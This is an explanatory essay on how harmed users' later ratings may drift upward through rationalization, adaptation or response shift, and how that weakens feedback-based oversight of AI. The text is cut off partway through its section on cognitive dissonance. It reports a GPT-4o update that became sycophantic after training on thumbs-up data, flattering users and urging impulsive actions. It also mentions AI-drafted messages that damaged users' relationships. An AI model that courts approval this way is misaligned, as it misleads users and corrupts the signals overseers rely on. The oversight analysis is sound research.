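# Do people excuse AI-caused harm after the fact, and does that weaken oversight?

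## How oversight depends on what people report about AI

Feedback-based oversight means correcting an AI system using people's ratings, complaints, reviews or reports about what it did. Companies that build chatbots rely on it during training and after release, and regulators rely on it when they collect accounts of accidents. An overseer is anyone whose judgement informs these corrections: a paid rater, a reviewer, an organisation that deploys the system, a regulator, or a user who presses a feedback button. Overseers can misjudge a harm in several ways, including by excusing it after they have experienced it.

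Suppose Ruth quarrels with an old friend over an unpaid loan. She asks an AI assistant what to write, and it drafts a complete message. She replies "perfect", taps the thumbs-up button and sends the message to her friend, though it sounds nothing like her. The friend finds it cold and blocks her number, and Ruth is miserable for weeks. Four months later, the assistant's developer sends her a survey, and she rates the assistant four out of five. She reasons that the friendship was ending anyway and that the message at least covered what she needed to say. But before the quarrel she would have called losing this friend a disaster, and nothing has happened since to make the loss less serious.

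The first half of this story has real counterparts. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes about fifty cases in which people sent romantic interests, relatives or ex-partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. The senders then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and often the relationship suffered or the recipient blocked them. The second half, where Ruth comes to accept the result and rates it well, is hypothetical. The questions are whether people do this and, if they do, whether it matters for oversight.

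### Four channels

People's judgements reach those who can change an AI system through training ratings, product feedback, human review and incident reports.

Training ratings act on the model most directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds to make it more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write down what a good answer is. But Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that it assumes raters recognise good performance and the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. Developers now also use other signals, such as grades from an AI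 model that checks answers against written principles. Human feedback is still central, according to Sharma and colleagues.

Product feedback comes from people using the finished system, through thumbs up or down, survey answers, comments and complaints. It is cheaper than the work of trained annotators, there is far more of it, and it comes from real situations. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, note that no official standards exist for how companies should design the tools that collect it. They also note that binary votes don't show what the person liked about an answer. On Claude, the vote applies to the whole conversation. Ruth's thumbs-up records that she was happy with a draft when she read it, but nothing about her friend.

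Companies can also use such votes to train their models, which the people casting them might not expect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that used an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please: it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI judged that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April.

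Human review is done by people whose job is to examine what a system does, such as a developer's own testers or outside auditors. They bring some expertise, but they have usually not lived through the consequences of the outputs they read. OpenAI had such reviewers on the GPT-4o update, and some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the company launched the update because users in a small trial liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, relays a further concern that human monitors may not keep up with the speed and complexity of the systems they watch.

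Incident reports are records of a harm or near miss that somebody files with an organisation, database or regulator. Some are voluntary. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. Others are a legal duty, and here the definitions are much narrower, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out. Under the European Union's AI Act a "serious incident" involves one of the following:

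- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The reporting deadline ranges from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California's law on frontier models, whose definition New York has adopted, focuses on catastrophic risk and loss of control. It also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer but nobody has yet been harmed. According to the National Law Review, the EU has postponed its obligations for many high-risk systems to December 2027, and for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028, but reporting duties for the largest general-purpose models remain in force.

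Ruth's lost friendship would presumably trigger none of these duties. The duties fall on companies, so even a more serious harm to her would often enter an official record only if the company learned of it, perhaps from her.

### Immediate and hindsight feedback

Ruth judged the assistant twice. Her thumbs-up was immediate feedback, which a person gives at the end of an interaction, before knowing its consequences. Her survey answer was hindsight feedback, which a person gives after seeing or living through those consequences.

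Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give the difference a mathematical form. If the interaction ends at time $k$, its worth to the user is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is what the user does, and $r$ is how good that is for someone with preferences $\theta$. The factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later moments, and $N$ is long enough for the outcome to arrive. At time $k$ Ruth can only predict this sum, and her prediction depends partly on what the assistant has just told her. A model that learns from immediate ratings can therefore score well by making people optimistic, whether or not the optimism is warranted. By time $k+N$ the outcome has arrived, so Ruth no longer has to predict it.

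OpenAI drew a related lesson from the GPT-4o episode. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

Because $\theta$ has no time index, the formula treats what Ruth cares about as fixed, so her later rating applies the same preferences with better information. If living through the loss changes $\theta$, or how she applies it, then in the survey she rates the outcome by a different standard from the one she held when she asked for help. Her rating could rise even though the outcome was just as bad. Anyone who trains AI on hindsight ratings has to account for this possibility.

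### The argument in four premises

The worry can be set out as follows.

1. People who have been harmed come to rate the outcome more favourably than their earlier standards allow.
2. The change reflects neither new information nor real recovery.
3. Oversight acts on those ratings and reports.
4. Other evidence does not make up the loss.

Overseers therefore correct less harm than they would if the same people, knowing the same facts, still judged by their earlier standards.

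Premise 1 compares a person's later rating with their standards before the harm, not with their mood just after it. In the first week, Ruth might have given the assistant one star because she was miserable. If she had settled on two stars by the summer, and would have thought two fair before the harm, her judgement has only calmed down. The premise holds for her only if her later rating is higher than two stars. This makes the premise awkward to test, because someone has to know what her standards were before the harm.

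Premise 2 covers only rationalization, which means finding reasons after the fact that make an outcome look better than one's earlier standards would allow. It excludes cases in which a kinder rating is correct. If Ruth learns that the friend had never meant to repay her, or if the friend calls and they make peace, her rating should rise, and an overseer would be wrong to discount the higher rating.

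Premise 3 applies to what people say after the harm, in surveys, complaints and incident reports, and to what they leave unsaid. It doesn't apply to Ruth's thumbs-up, which came before the harm and so can't have been distorted by a later change of heart, though it may well be misleading for another reason. If Ruth has since decided that the message did her no real damage, she has no reason to complain. An overseer who counts complaints can't distinguish her from a satisfied user, or from someone who is still angry but can't be bothered to complain. Sharma and colleagues caution that people who do recognise a bad result may never return to the assistant to say so. Rao and colleagues add that people may not report harm because reporting is too burdensome or because they don't know that they can.

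A developer would probably dispute premise 4. Companies have automated classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and other monitors that check the logs later. A reviewer could read Ruth's transcript and see that the advice was poor without asking her, or her friend could complain.

This reply has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A fault in a cloud service should be easier to detect automatically than the end of a friendship. They also argue that companies may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, so detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. In Ruth's case, the transcript stops at "perfect", and the information that would show the advice was bad appeared later, on someone else's phone.

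Adding more sources of evidence helps only if they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai illustrate this with ten safeguards, each of which has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability stays at 10%, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. A survey answer, a complaint and an interview with Ruth all depend on her present view of what happened, while the transcript and the friend's account do not. How strongly premise 4 supports the argument therefore depends on how much of the evidence about a given kind of harm comes from the harmed person alone, which will differ a good deal between, say, faulty code and bad personal advice.

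### Rival expectations

Liang and colleagues would instead expect Ruth's rating to have dropped once her friend blocked her, because they think hindsight improves judgement by replacing a guess with an observation. In one of their examples, a chatbot wrongly tells a shopper that a product has the 8K resolution the shopper asked for. The shopper is pleased at the end of the chat and discovers the error at home. Their view would be supported if hindsight feedback matched an independent measure of the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement, more closely than immediate feedback does. Ratings that rise over the months among people whose outcome has stayed equally bad, and who have learned nothing new, would count against it.

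Both views could be right. Ruth's rating of four out of five might be more accurate than her thumbs-up and still be too generous. So even if a study finds that hindsight feedback is better than immediate feedback, people may still be excusing harm after the fact. To rule that out, someone has to compare the later rating with a standard recorded before the harm.

Harm may also turn people against AI, so that they rate the system lower, complain, warn their friends and stop using it, perhaps out of proportion to the failure. A participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, leaving replies only from "people who are unhappy". If that is typical, the feedback overrepresents harm, and overseers may overcorrect. Evidence that harm turns people against AI would be ratings that fall after a bad outcome at least as far as its severity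 warrants, and that stay down. Researchers would need to track ratings over time because someone who writes an angry review in the first week may feel differently by the sixth month. They would also need to follow the people who quit. If everyone who is angry leaves, the average rating among the remaining users rises even though no one has changed their mind, which could easily be mistaken for rationalization.

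Some harm goes unnoticed. Instead of blocking Ruth, the friend might just reply more slowly until, over a year, the friendship lapses, and Ruth might put this down to the friend's new job. She would rate the assistant highly without excusing anything, because she wouldn't know it had done any harm. If most harm from AI is of this sort, how people respond to the harm they recognise is a minor issue. Evidence for this would be independent records of damage to people who report no problem when asked.

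People give the same high rating whether they excused a harm or didn't notice it, so you can't tell which from the rating alone. You can tell by asking them to describe what happened, because someone who excused the harm can name it and will explain why it was not so bad, while someone who missed it won't have a harm to name. Another test is to tell them about the harm. If Ruth lowers her rating after learning that the message drove her friend away, she hadn't noticed the harm. If she already knew, or quickly finds a reason why it was for the best, more information will not fix her feedback.

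## Rationalization, adaptation, sense-making and learning told apart

People may end up rating a bad result well because they excused the harm or didn't notice it. They may also have calmed down, found an explanation they can live with, started to use the scale differently, or discovered that the result did them some good. An overseer who sees only the star ratings can't tell which of these happened.

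Suppose six people each hold $30,000 in a five-year savings bond and ask an AI assistant where to keep the money. The assistant advises all of them to cash in the bond early and move the money to an ordinary savings account, and wrongly says there is no exit charge. All six rate the advice five stars out of five and follow it. The bond provider then charges each of them $3,000 for leaving early. A year later, the assistant's developer asks how well the advice served them financially, and all six give it four stars.

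Suppose also that, before any of this, a researcher had asked all six to rate a made-up case of the same kind, in which a customer loses $3,000 and gets nothing in return, and that each had given it two stars.

### Six reasons for four stars

Alan is rationalizing when he decides that the bond was a poor product and that he is better off without it, because he used to think well of it and has learned nothing about it since. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) defines rationalization as what happens when a person acts first and then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, often going on to adopt them. Alan fits this definition because he cashed in the bond himself. But people can also find excuses for something they didn't do, such as the assistant's mistake about the charge. In a commentary on Cushman's article, Laurin and Jettinghoff point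 out that some psychologists already use the word more widely, to include people who see the bad features of their society in a better light.

Another of the commentaries, by the philosophers Ellis and Schwitzgebel, suggests a test. If someone gives their real reason for a belief, you can change their mind by showing that the reason is false, whereas someone who is rationalizing will give a new reason. An interviewer could show Alan that his bond paid more than any comparable account. If he lowers his rating, he had made an ordinary mistake. If he replies that he never liked having money tied up, and later that the charge at least taught him to read the small print, then none of these reasons is what keeps his rating at four. A single change of reason is weak evidence of rationalization, since people often have more than one real reason.

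Bea was furious for a month and now rarely thinks about the money. Her anger has faded, which is adaptation, and she answers the survey according to how she feels. The interviewer can detect this by asking about the feeling and the loss separately. Bea would say that the charge no longer bothers her, but that the $3,000 was still wasted and she would go to some trouble to avoid paying it again. Alan wouldn't agree that the money was wasted.

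Colin has tried to work out what went wrong. He believes the assistant relied on an old version of the provider's terms, from before the charge existed, and now that the mistake makes sense to him he no longer holds it against the assistant. This is sense-making, which means building an explanation of an unexpected event that lets a person carry on. The explanation doesn't have to excuse the mistake. Colin could equally have concluded that the assistant invents figures, and given it one star. Suppose someone checks his explanation and tells him that the old terms included the charge too. If he changes his rating, he was trying to understand what happened. If he keeps the four stars and looks for another forgiving explanation, he is doing what Alan does.

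The line between the two is not sharp. Railton, also commenting on the article, says that people try to make sense of their feelings as well as their actions, and that this can calm them. In reply, Cushman treats the whole search for meaning as related to rationalization. Still, the difference matters to a developer. Colin's four stars are as wrong as Alan's, because his explanation doesn't get his money back. But if he is right about the outdated terms, the developer can learn from his comment what to fix.

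Devi's sister lost her house to a fraud during the year. Devi now reserves one star for disasters of that size, and a $3,000 charge seems to her a four-star sort of problem. This is response shift, a change in what a person's rating means. The term comes from education research, according to *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, where Howard and colleagues used it to explain why people's answers on questionnaires didn't match their interviews. Health researchers took it up because patients rate their own quality of life before and after an illness. They distinguish three forms, which *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* sets out:

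- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standards. This is what happened to Devi.
- Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of the thing counts. Devi might have come to care more about getting at her money quickly than about the return on it.
- Reconceptualization is a change in what the person takes the thing to be. She might have started to count "it got me thinking about my savings" as a financial benefit.

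An interviewer can look for recalibration by asking Devi to rate things unrelated to the assistant, such as an overpriced car repair, and comparing her answers with her earlier ones. If she now rates those more generously too, her scale has moved. Alan's ratings of car repairs should not have changed, because he has no need to excuse them.

Some researchers use the term "response shift" more broadly. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* applies it whenever a change in what is being measured does not fully explain the change in people's scores. By that definition, Alan and Bea would also show response shift. This is reasonable for correcting a score but doesn't help explain why the score changed.

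Ed's roof began to leak in the spring, and he paid for the repair from the savings account. He later worked out that if his money had still been in the bond, he would have had to borrow and pay nearly $3,000 in interest. He has learned about a real benefit, and his standards haven't changed. If the made-up case had included a leaking roof, he would have given it four stars at the time. His rating should also respond to evidence, so if his bank tells him he could have had the loan interest-free, he should go back down to two.

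Fran has never noticed the charge. The provider paid the balance into her account and she didn't compare the figures. She took off one star because the new account pays slightly less interest than she expected. Unlike the other five, she can't name the harm when asked.

### The rating shift

The rating shift is the gap between a harmed person's later rating and the one an equally informed person would give by the standards held before the harm. Three ratings are needed to work with it:

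- $R$ is the rating that the harmed person gives later.
- $B$ is the rating that someone would give who knows exactly what the harmed person now knows, and applies the earlier standards.
- $F$ is the rating that someone would give who applies the same earlier standards and knows all the relevant facts.

The total error in a rating is then

$$R - F = (R - B) + (B - F)$$

The first bracket is the rating shift. The second is the part of the error that comes from missing information.

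| Person | Reason for the four stars | $R$ | $B$ | $F$ | Rating shift | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | Rationalization | 4 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Bea | Adaptation | 4 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Colin | Sense-making | 4 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Devi | Response shift | 4 | 2 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| Ed | Learning about a benefit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fran | Never noticed | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | +2 |

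Only Ed's rating accurately shows an overseer how the advice turned out. The other five are each two stars too high. Fran's rating shift is zero because anyone who knew as little as she does would also give four stars, so the developer can correct her rating by telling her about the charge. That won't work with Alan, Bea, Colin or Devi, who already know about it.

Four of the six have a positive rating shift, but Alan is the only clear case of rationalization. A rating shift therefore shows that people judge the result more kindly than they once would have, but not why. How to interpret a rating also depends on the survey question. If the developer had asked how people feel about the episode now, Bea's four stars would be accurate.

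It might seem easier to compare each person's ratings before and after the harm. Call the rating on the day of the advice $R_0$. All six gave five stars then and four stars a year later, so all six fell by one star, and the developer would probably conclude that the advice had been a mild disappointment. But the fall has two parts:

$$R - R_0 = (R - B) + (B - R_0)$$

News of the charge should have lowered Alan's rating from five to two, but rationalization then raised it by two, to four. Ed's rating fell from five to four only because of what he learned over the year. Both ratings fell by one overall, and $B$ can't be calculated from the two ratings, so they can't be used to tell Alan's case from Ed's. Devi's two ratings are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't mean much.

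Someone therefore has to estimate $B$ separately, either by using the researcher's made-up case or by giving people who had similar standards, but haven't been through it themselves, a full account of what happened. A made-up case may leave out something important, such as a leaking roof, and other people's standards are never quite the same. The definition uses the earlier standards as its reference point, but it doesn't assume that they were better or settle whether people's changed values deserve more weight than their old ones.

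### Memory, hindsight and luck

Three well-known effects are easy to confuse with these processes. The first, choice-supportive memory, is a tendency to remember an option as better than it was because you chose it, and the rejected options as worse. Suppose Alan remembers the assistant warning him that there might be a charge, but the transcript shows that it promised the opposite. He is wrong about what happened, whereas a person who rationalizes can have every fact right and still judge them too leniently. The two often occur together, but showing Alan the transcript helps to separate them. If he then lowers his rating to two stars, his memory was at fault, but if he finds another reason to give four, memory alone doesn't explain the rating.

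Hindsight bias is the tendency, once you know how something turned out, to think it was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, describe how Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He told people how a scenario had ended and asked what probability others who didn't know the ending would assign to it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities those others actually gave. The bias differs from hindsight feedback, but it could move a hindsight rating in either direction. Someone who now thinks the exit charge was obvious may blame the assistant for missing it, or blame themselves for not checking and excuse the assistant. To detect the bias, a researcher needs a record of what the person expected at the time.

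Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when you know everything the decision-maker knew. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70 points.

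Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online. The students in the earlier study had seen both endings, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. This time each person saw only one ending. Ratings were 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, a large difference. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count gave ratings about 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, though that estimate is imprecise.

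So outcome bias lowers ratings after a bad result, while rationalization raises them. If the assistant had correctly told its users that one provider in twenty applies an exit charge, those who paid the charge would probably have rated the same advice lower than those who didn't. Both effects could act on one person and partly cancel out, so a rating might look fair by accident. The participants in these experiments judged hypothetical patients and had lost nothing themselves, so the results don't show which effect is stronger in someone who has lost something.

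Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey note that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when you don't know what the decision-maker knew. Most users are in that position with an AI assistant, so they are often right to rate it lower after a loss. Outcomes also become more informative over a series of similar decisions. A developer who sees a thousand customers incur the same charge can learn something about the assistant that no single customer could. Ed's four stars, however, are accurate about his finances but not about the advice, since the assistant was wrong about the charge and knew nothing about his roof. An overseer who treats his rating as a measure of the advice's quality will be misled by his luck.

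### Can rationalization be useful?

Alan's way of thinking seems like a defect. If cashing in the bond was a mistake, changing his beliefs to fit it only makes those beliefs wrong too. Cushman gives the example of someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks to the living room. It would be foolish for that person to conclude that the cookies must be in the living room. Why, then, would people have evolved to reason like this?

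Cushman argues that a good deal of behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, rather than from reasoning or error. Evolution, experience and culture have shaped these so that they usually work, so someone who follows them is using information they may never have put into words. If they ask what beliefs and goals would have made their action sensible, and then adopt those, they turn that information into something they can reason with.

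In Fiji, for example, it is taboo for pregnant women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic, but the women generally avoid them because of the taboo and don't know the details. Suppose one of them decides that she avoids a fish because it is dangerous. That wasn't her reason, but the fish is dangerous, and she can now work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby either. Cushman calls this a "useful fiction".

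Alan might gain something similar. Perhaps he followed the assistant so readily because he grew up in a family that always kept cash within reach. When he says that he never liked having money tied up, he may be turning an old habit into a goal that could help him choose his next account.

Weinberg and Weinberg raise a serious objection to this in their commentary. Rationalizing a habit is useful only if the habit is good, and habits become good through repetition and feedback. People get plenty of both when driving to work but very little when saving for retirement. They imagine a worker who sees older colleagues saving little, copies them without realising it, and then decides that there is no need to save more. This is an expensive mistake, because the older colleagues have more generous pensions. The invented reason makes it worse, because a worker who knew they were copying their colleagues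 could notice that the pensions differ. Alan's decision is similar. He may cash in a bond early only once or twice in his life, and nobody has had long to develop good habits about taking financial advice from a chatbot.

In a reply to the commentaries, Cushman accepts much of this. He agrees that instincts, norms and habits now go out of date faster, and suggests that people may adjust how far they trust each of them as circumstances change. He also distinguishes "self-benefitting" rationalization, which extracts useful information and tends to improve later reasoning, from "self-serving" rationalization, which makes a person look better and tends to make their reasoning worse. He leaves open whether the same mental mechanism produces both. If it does, Alan may be unable to tell which kind he is engaged in.

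Alan's rationalization can make his rating inaccurate even if it is entirely of the useful kind. That kind improves his future decisions, but the developer wants to know what the advice did to him in the past. In Cushman's theory, the new beliefs can be wrong about why a person acted, as long as they help the person act well later. This doesn't matter for the woman in Fiji, because nobody relies on her for an accurate account of her motives. But the developer relies on Alan's rating, which is two stars too high no matter how much he has learned.

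The exception is if Alan had always disliked tying up his money but never said so. Then the made-up case left out something he already cared about, $B$ should be higher than two, and some of his apparent rating shift is self-knowledge. His bank records might help settle this. Years of large balances in instant-access accounts would suggest an old preference, whereas a series of earlier bonds, each held to term, would suggest that he acquired the preference after the charge.

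## Cognitive dissonance: do people come to favour what they chose or cannot escape?

After losing $3,000, Alan decided that his savings bond had been a poor product anyway, much as cognitive dissonance theory would predict. The American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory in 1957, and most psychology textbooks still teach it. It is probably the most familiar reason to think that people will excuse harm from AI. But the evidence for it is uneven, and some of the most famous studies have held up badly.

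### Festinger's theory

Festinger used "cognition" to mean anything a person believes, wants or knows about their own behaviour. Two cognitions are dissonant if one goes against what the other would lead you to expect. For example, "I cashed in the bond" is dissonant with "cashing in the bond cost me $3,000 and gained me nothing". Holding both is unpleasant, and Festinger thought the discomfort pushes people to change something, much as hunger pushes them to eat.

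The discomfort is greater when the conflicting cognitions matter more to the person, and smaller when other cognitions support what the person did. Psychologists often write this as a ratio:

$$M = \frac{D}{D + C}$$

Here $M$ is the amount of dissonance, $D$ is the total importance of the cognitions that conflict with the act, and $C$ is the total importance of those that support it. Suppose the lost money has a weight of 6 for Alan and the convenience of ready cash a weight of 2. His dissonance is then 6/8, or 0.75. If he decides that the bond was a poor product, he adds perhaps 4 to $C$, and the ratio falls to 6/12, or 0.5. If he instead tells himself that $3,000 is not much over a lifetime, $D$ might shrink to 2, which also brings the ratio to 0.5. He can't undo cashing in the bond, so he has to change his opinions to reduce the dissonance.

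Both of these changes would make Alan kinder to the assistant. But he could also say that the assistant told him to do it, which would relieve him of responsibility but lower his opinion of it. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that Alan will do something about his discomfort, but not whether he will rate the assistant higher or lower. Experimenters have usually dealt with this by trying to block every way of reducing discomfort except a change of attitude.

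### Three classic experiments

In an induced-compliance experiment, people act against their own opinion, and the researcher checks whether their opinion changes to match. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students spend an hour on deliberately boring tasks such as turning pegs. They then paid some of them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average was −0.45 among students who hadn't told the lie, −0.05 among those who got $20 and +1.35 among those who got $1. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify a small lie, but that the students who got $1 lacked that justification and so came to believe the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

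Effort justification is the idea that people value something more if they suffered to get it. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, recruited 63 women students for a discussion group about sex. Some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter before they could join. Others read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then listened to a recording of the group, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women who had read the explicit material gave the discussion 97.6 points on average, compared with 81.8 from those who had read milder words and 80.2 from those who had read nothing. Gerard and Mathewson later got a similar result using electric shocks, which addresses the objection that explicit passages might make anyone more curious about a group that discusses sex.

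The third design is called free choice. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, asked women students to rate household products such as a toaster and a coffee maker on an eight-point scale. Each then chose one of two products to keep and rated them all again. When the two started with similar ratings, the chosen one rose by 0.32 points and the rejected one fell by 0.53, so the gap between them grew by 0.85. When one was initially rated clearly higher, the gap grew by only 0.37. Women who received a product as a gift, without choosing, didn't change their ratings of it. On Brehm's account, a close decision leaves more to regret, and people remove the regret by exaggerating the difference.

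All three situations have rough counterparts in the use of AI. A user might think a message is too harsh but send it because the assistant drafted it, spend months learning to work with a system, or choose one assistant over a similar one.

### The 2024 replication

Induced compliance became the standard test of the theory, usually with an essay in place of the lie. Researchers also began to vary whether people felt free to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. The reasoning is that someone who had to write the essay can blame the experimenter, while someone who agreed to write it can only adjust their own opinion. FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, a page on the theory's replication record, traces the emphasis on choice to Brehm and Cohen's 1962 revision and notes that choice also helped distinguish dissonance from rival explanations.

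In a typical study of this kind, Croyle and Cooper (1983) had thirty students who opposed an alcohol ban on their campus write essays about it, ten in each condition. Those who freely agreed to argue for the ban shifted their views towards it much more than the others did. The effect size was $d = 2.40$, where $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Effects in social psychology are more often around 0.3 or 0.4, so this one was suspiciously large.

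In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with changes meant to fix its weaknesses. They registered the design and main analyses in advance. They recruited 4,898 people, almost all students, in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories the essay was about raising tuition fees. Two used other unpopular ideas, harder exams and classes at six in the morning.

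At least a week beforehand, in all but two of the laboratories, the students rated the proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree), among other topics. In the laboratory they read that a university committee was collecting arguments, and had enough of those against a fee rise. The researchers assigned each session at random to one of three conditions:

- Students with high choice heard that it was "completely up to you" whether to write in favour of the rise, and signed a form saying that they understood this.
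- Students with low choice heard simply that they should begin, and also wrote in favour of the rise.
- Students in the neutral condition had high choice, but suggested other topics for future committees to look into.

The students had up to five minutes to write three short arguments, and then rated the fee rise again. The researchers excluded, among others, people who had guessed the purpose of the study and one laboratory where too many refused to take part. This left final ratings from 3,822 students. For 2,724 of them, the researchers could also measure the change since the earlier survey.

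| Condition | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Attitude after writing (1–9) | Change since earlier survey | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| In favour, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The instructions clearly affected how free the students felt, with a difference of about two points on the scale ($d = 0.77$). But the extra freedom had no detectable effect on their attitudes. The difference in attitude change between high and low choice was $d = 0.017$ (95% confidence interval −0.071 to 0.11), and Vaidis and colleagues had designed the study to be very likely to detect an effect of 0.20. The result was the same when they left out students who hadn't followed the essay instructions and when they used a four-question measure of attitude, and it did not vary significantly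 between laboratories.

Students who had freely argued for the fee rise did move further towards it than students who had written about something else ($d = 0.31$, interval 0.22 to 0.41). In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers comments that this "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory, that inconsistency changes attitudes.

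The shift was small, though. The students with high choice went from 1.60 to 2.60 on a nine-point scale, so on average they still firmly opposed the rise. The neutral group, which argued for nothing, also moved up by about half a point, perhaps because people who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down. The essay itself therefore accounts for only about half a point of the shift.

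It is also unclear whether dissonance caused this half point. The students may simply have persuaded themselves, since anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee rise may find one or two convincing. Vaidis and colleagues note in favour of dissonance that the essay writers felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, which self-persuasion doesn't require. But among the students who freely argued for the rise, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to it, and a simple reading of the theory predicts the opposite. The students reported their discomfort only after giving their attitude, so those who had already changed their minds may have remembered less discomfort.

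### The dispute over choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists and longtime dissonance researchers, argued in a published commentary that the low-choice condition had failed. Its average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance, which would have changed their attitudes too. They also suggested students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter. They thought the essays were too long and the unrelated task at the start might have weakened the effect.

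Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They compared their figure for how free participants felt with those from 61 studies, and agreed that theirs was higher than most. But nine of those studies had reported an even higher figure in their low-choice conditions, and their results had still been interpreted as support for the theory. They also argued that if the pandemic had absorbed the students' discomfort, it should have removed the effect of the essay too, which it did not. And if a short unrelated task is enough to prevent dissonance, it would be hard to find any in everyday life, because people are nearly always doing something else.

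They also criticised the earlier research more broadly. They collected 104 studies that used the essay task and manipulated choice. The median study had 13.5 people in each condition and the largest had 70, but a study with two groups needs 86 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43. With groups this small, only a large difference reaches statistical significance, so if researchers mostly publish significant results, the published effects will be too large. None of the earlier studies had registered its analyses in advance. Sleegers and colleagues also point out that the theory allows so many ways to relieve dissonance that its defenders can explain away almost any failure. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, since they tested only one design.

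In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column for general readers, the Harmon-Joneses also criticise the choice of the 1983 article for replication, because only one of its two experiments found the expected change in attitude. The criticism is fair, but the mixed result also counts against the older evidence, because textbooks and reviews had relied on studies like this one.

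Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) challenge this finding in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, which reanalyses the same data by how free the students said they had felt, rather than by which instructions they had heard. Students who argued for the fee rise moved towards it only if they reported high freedom of choice, as the original theory would suggest.

But the students' feeling of freedom was not randomly assigned in this comparison. Someone who hates the idea of higher fees might both resent having to argue for them and refuse to change their mind, which would produce the same pattern without any dissonance. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that the theory doesn't explain why students in the neutral group who felt freer changed their attitudes less. The random comparison seems more informative. Random assignment raised the feeling of freedom by two points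 but barely changed attitudes. Perhaps only a much stronger sense of compulsion would have made a difference, but that would need testing.

### When a choice only reveals a preference

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) describes a different problem with free-choice studies. A person's choice reveals what they already liked, so their attitude can appear to change even when it hasn't.

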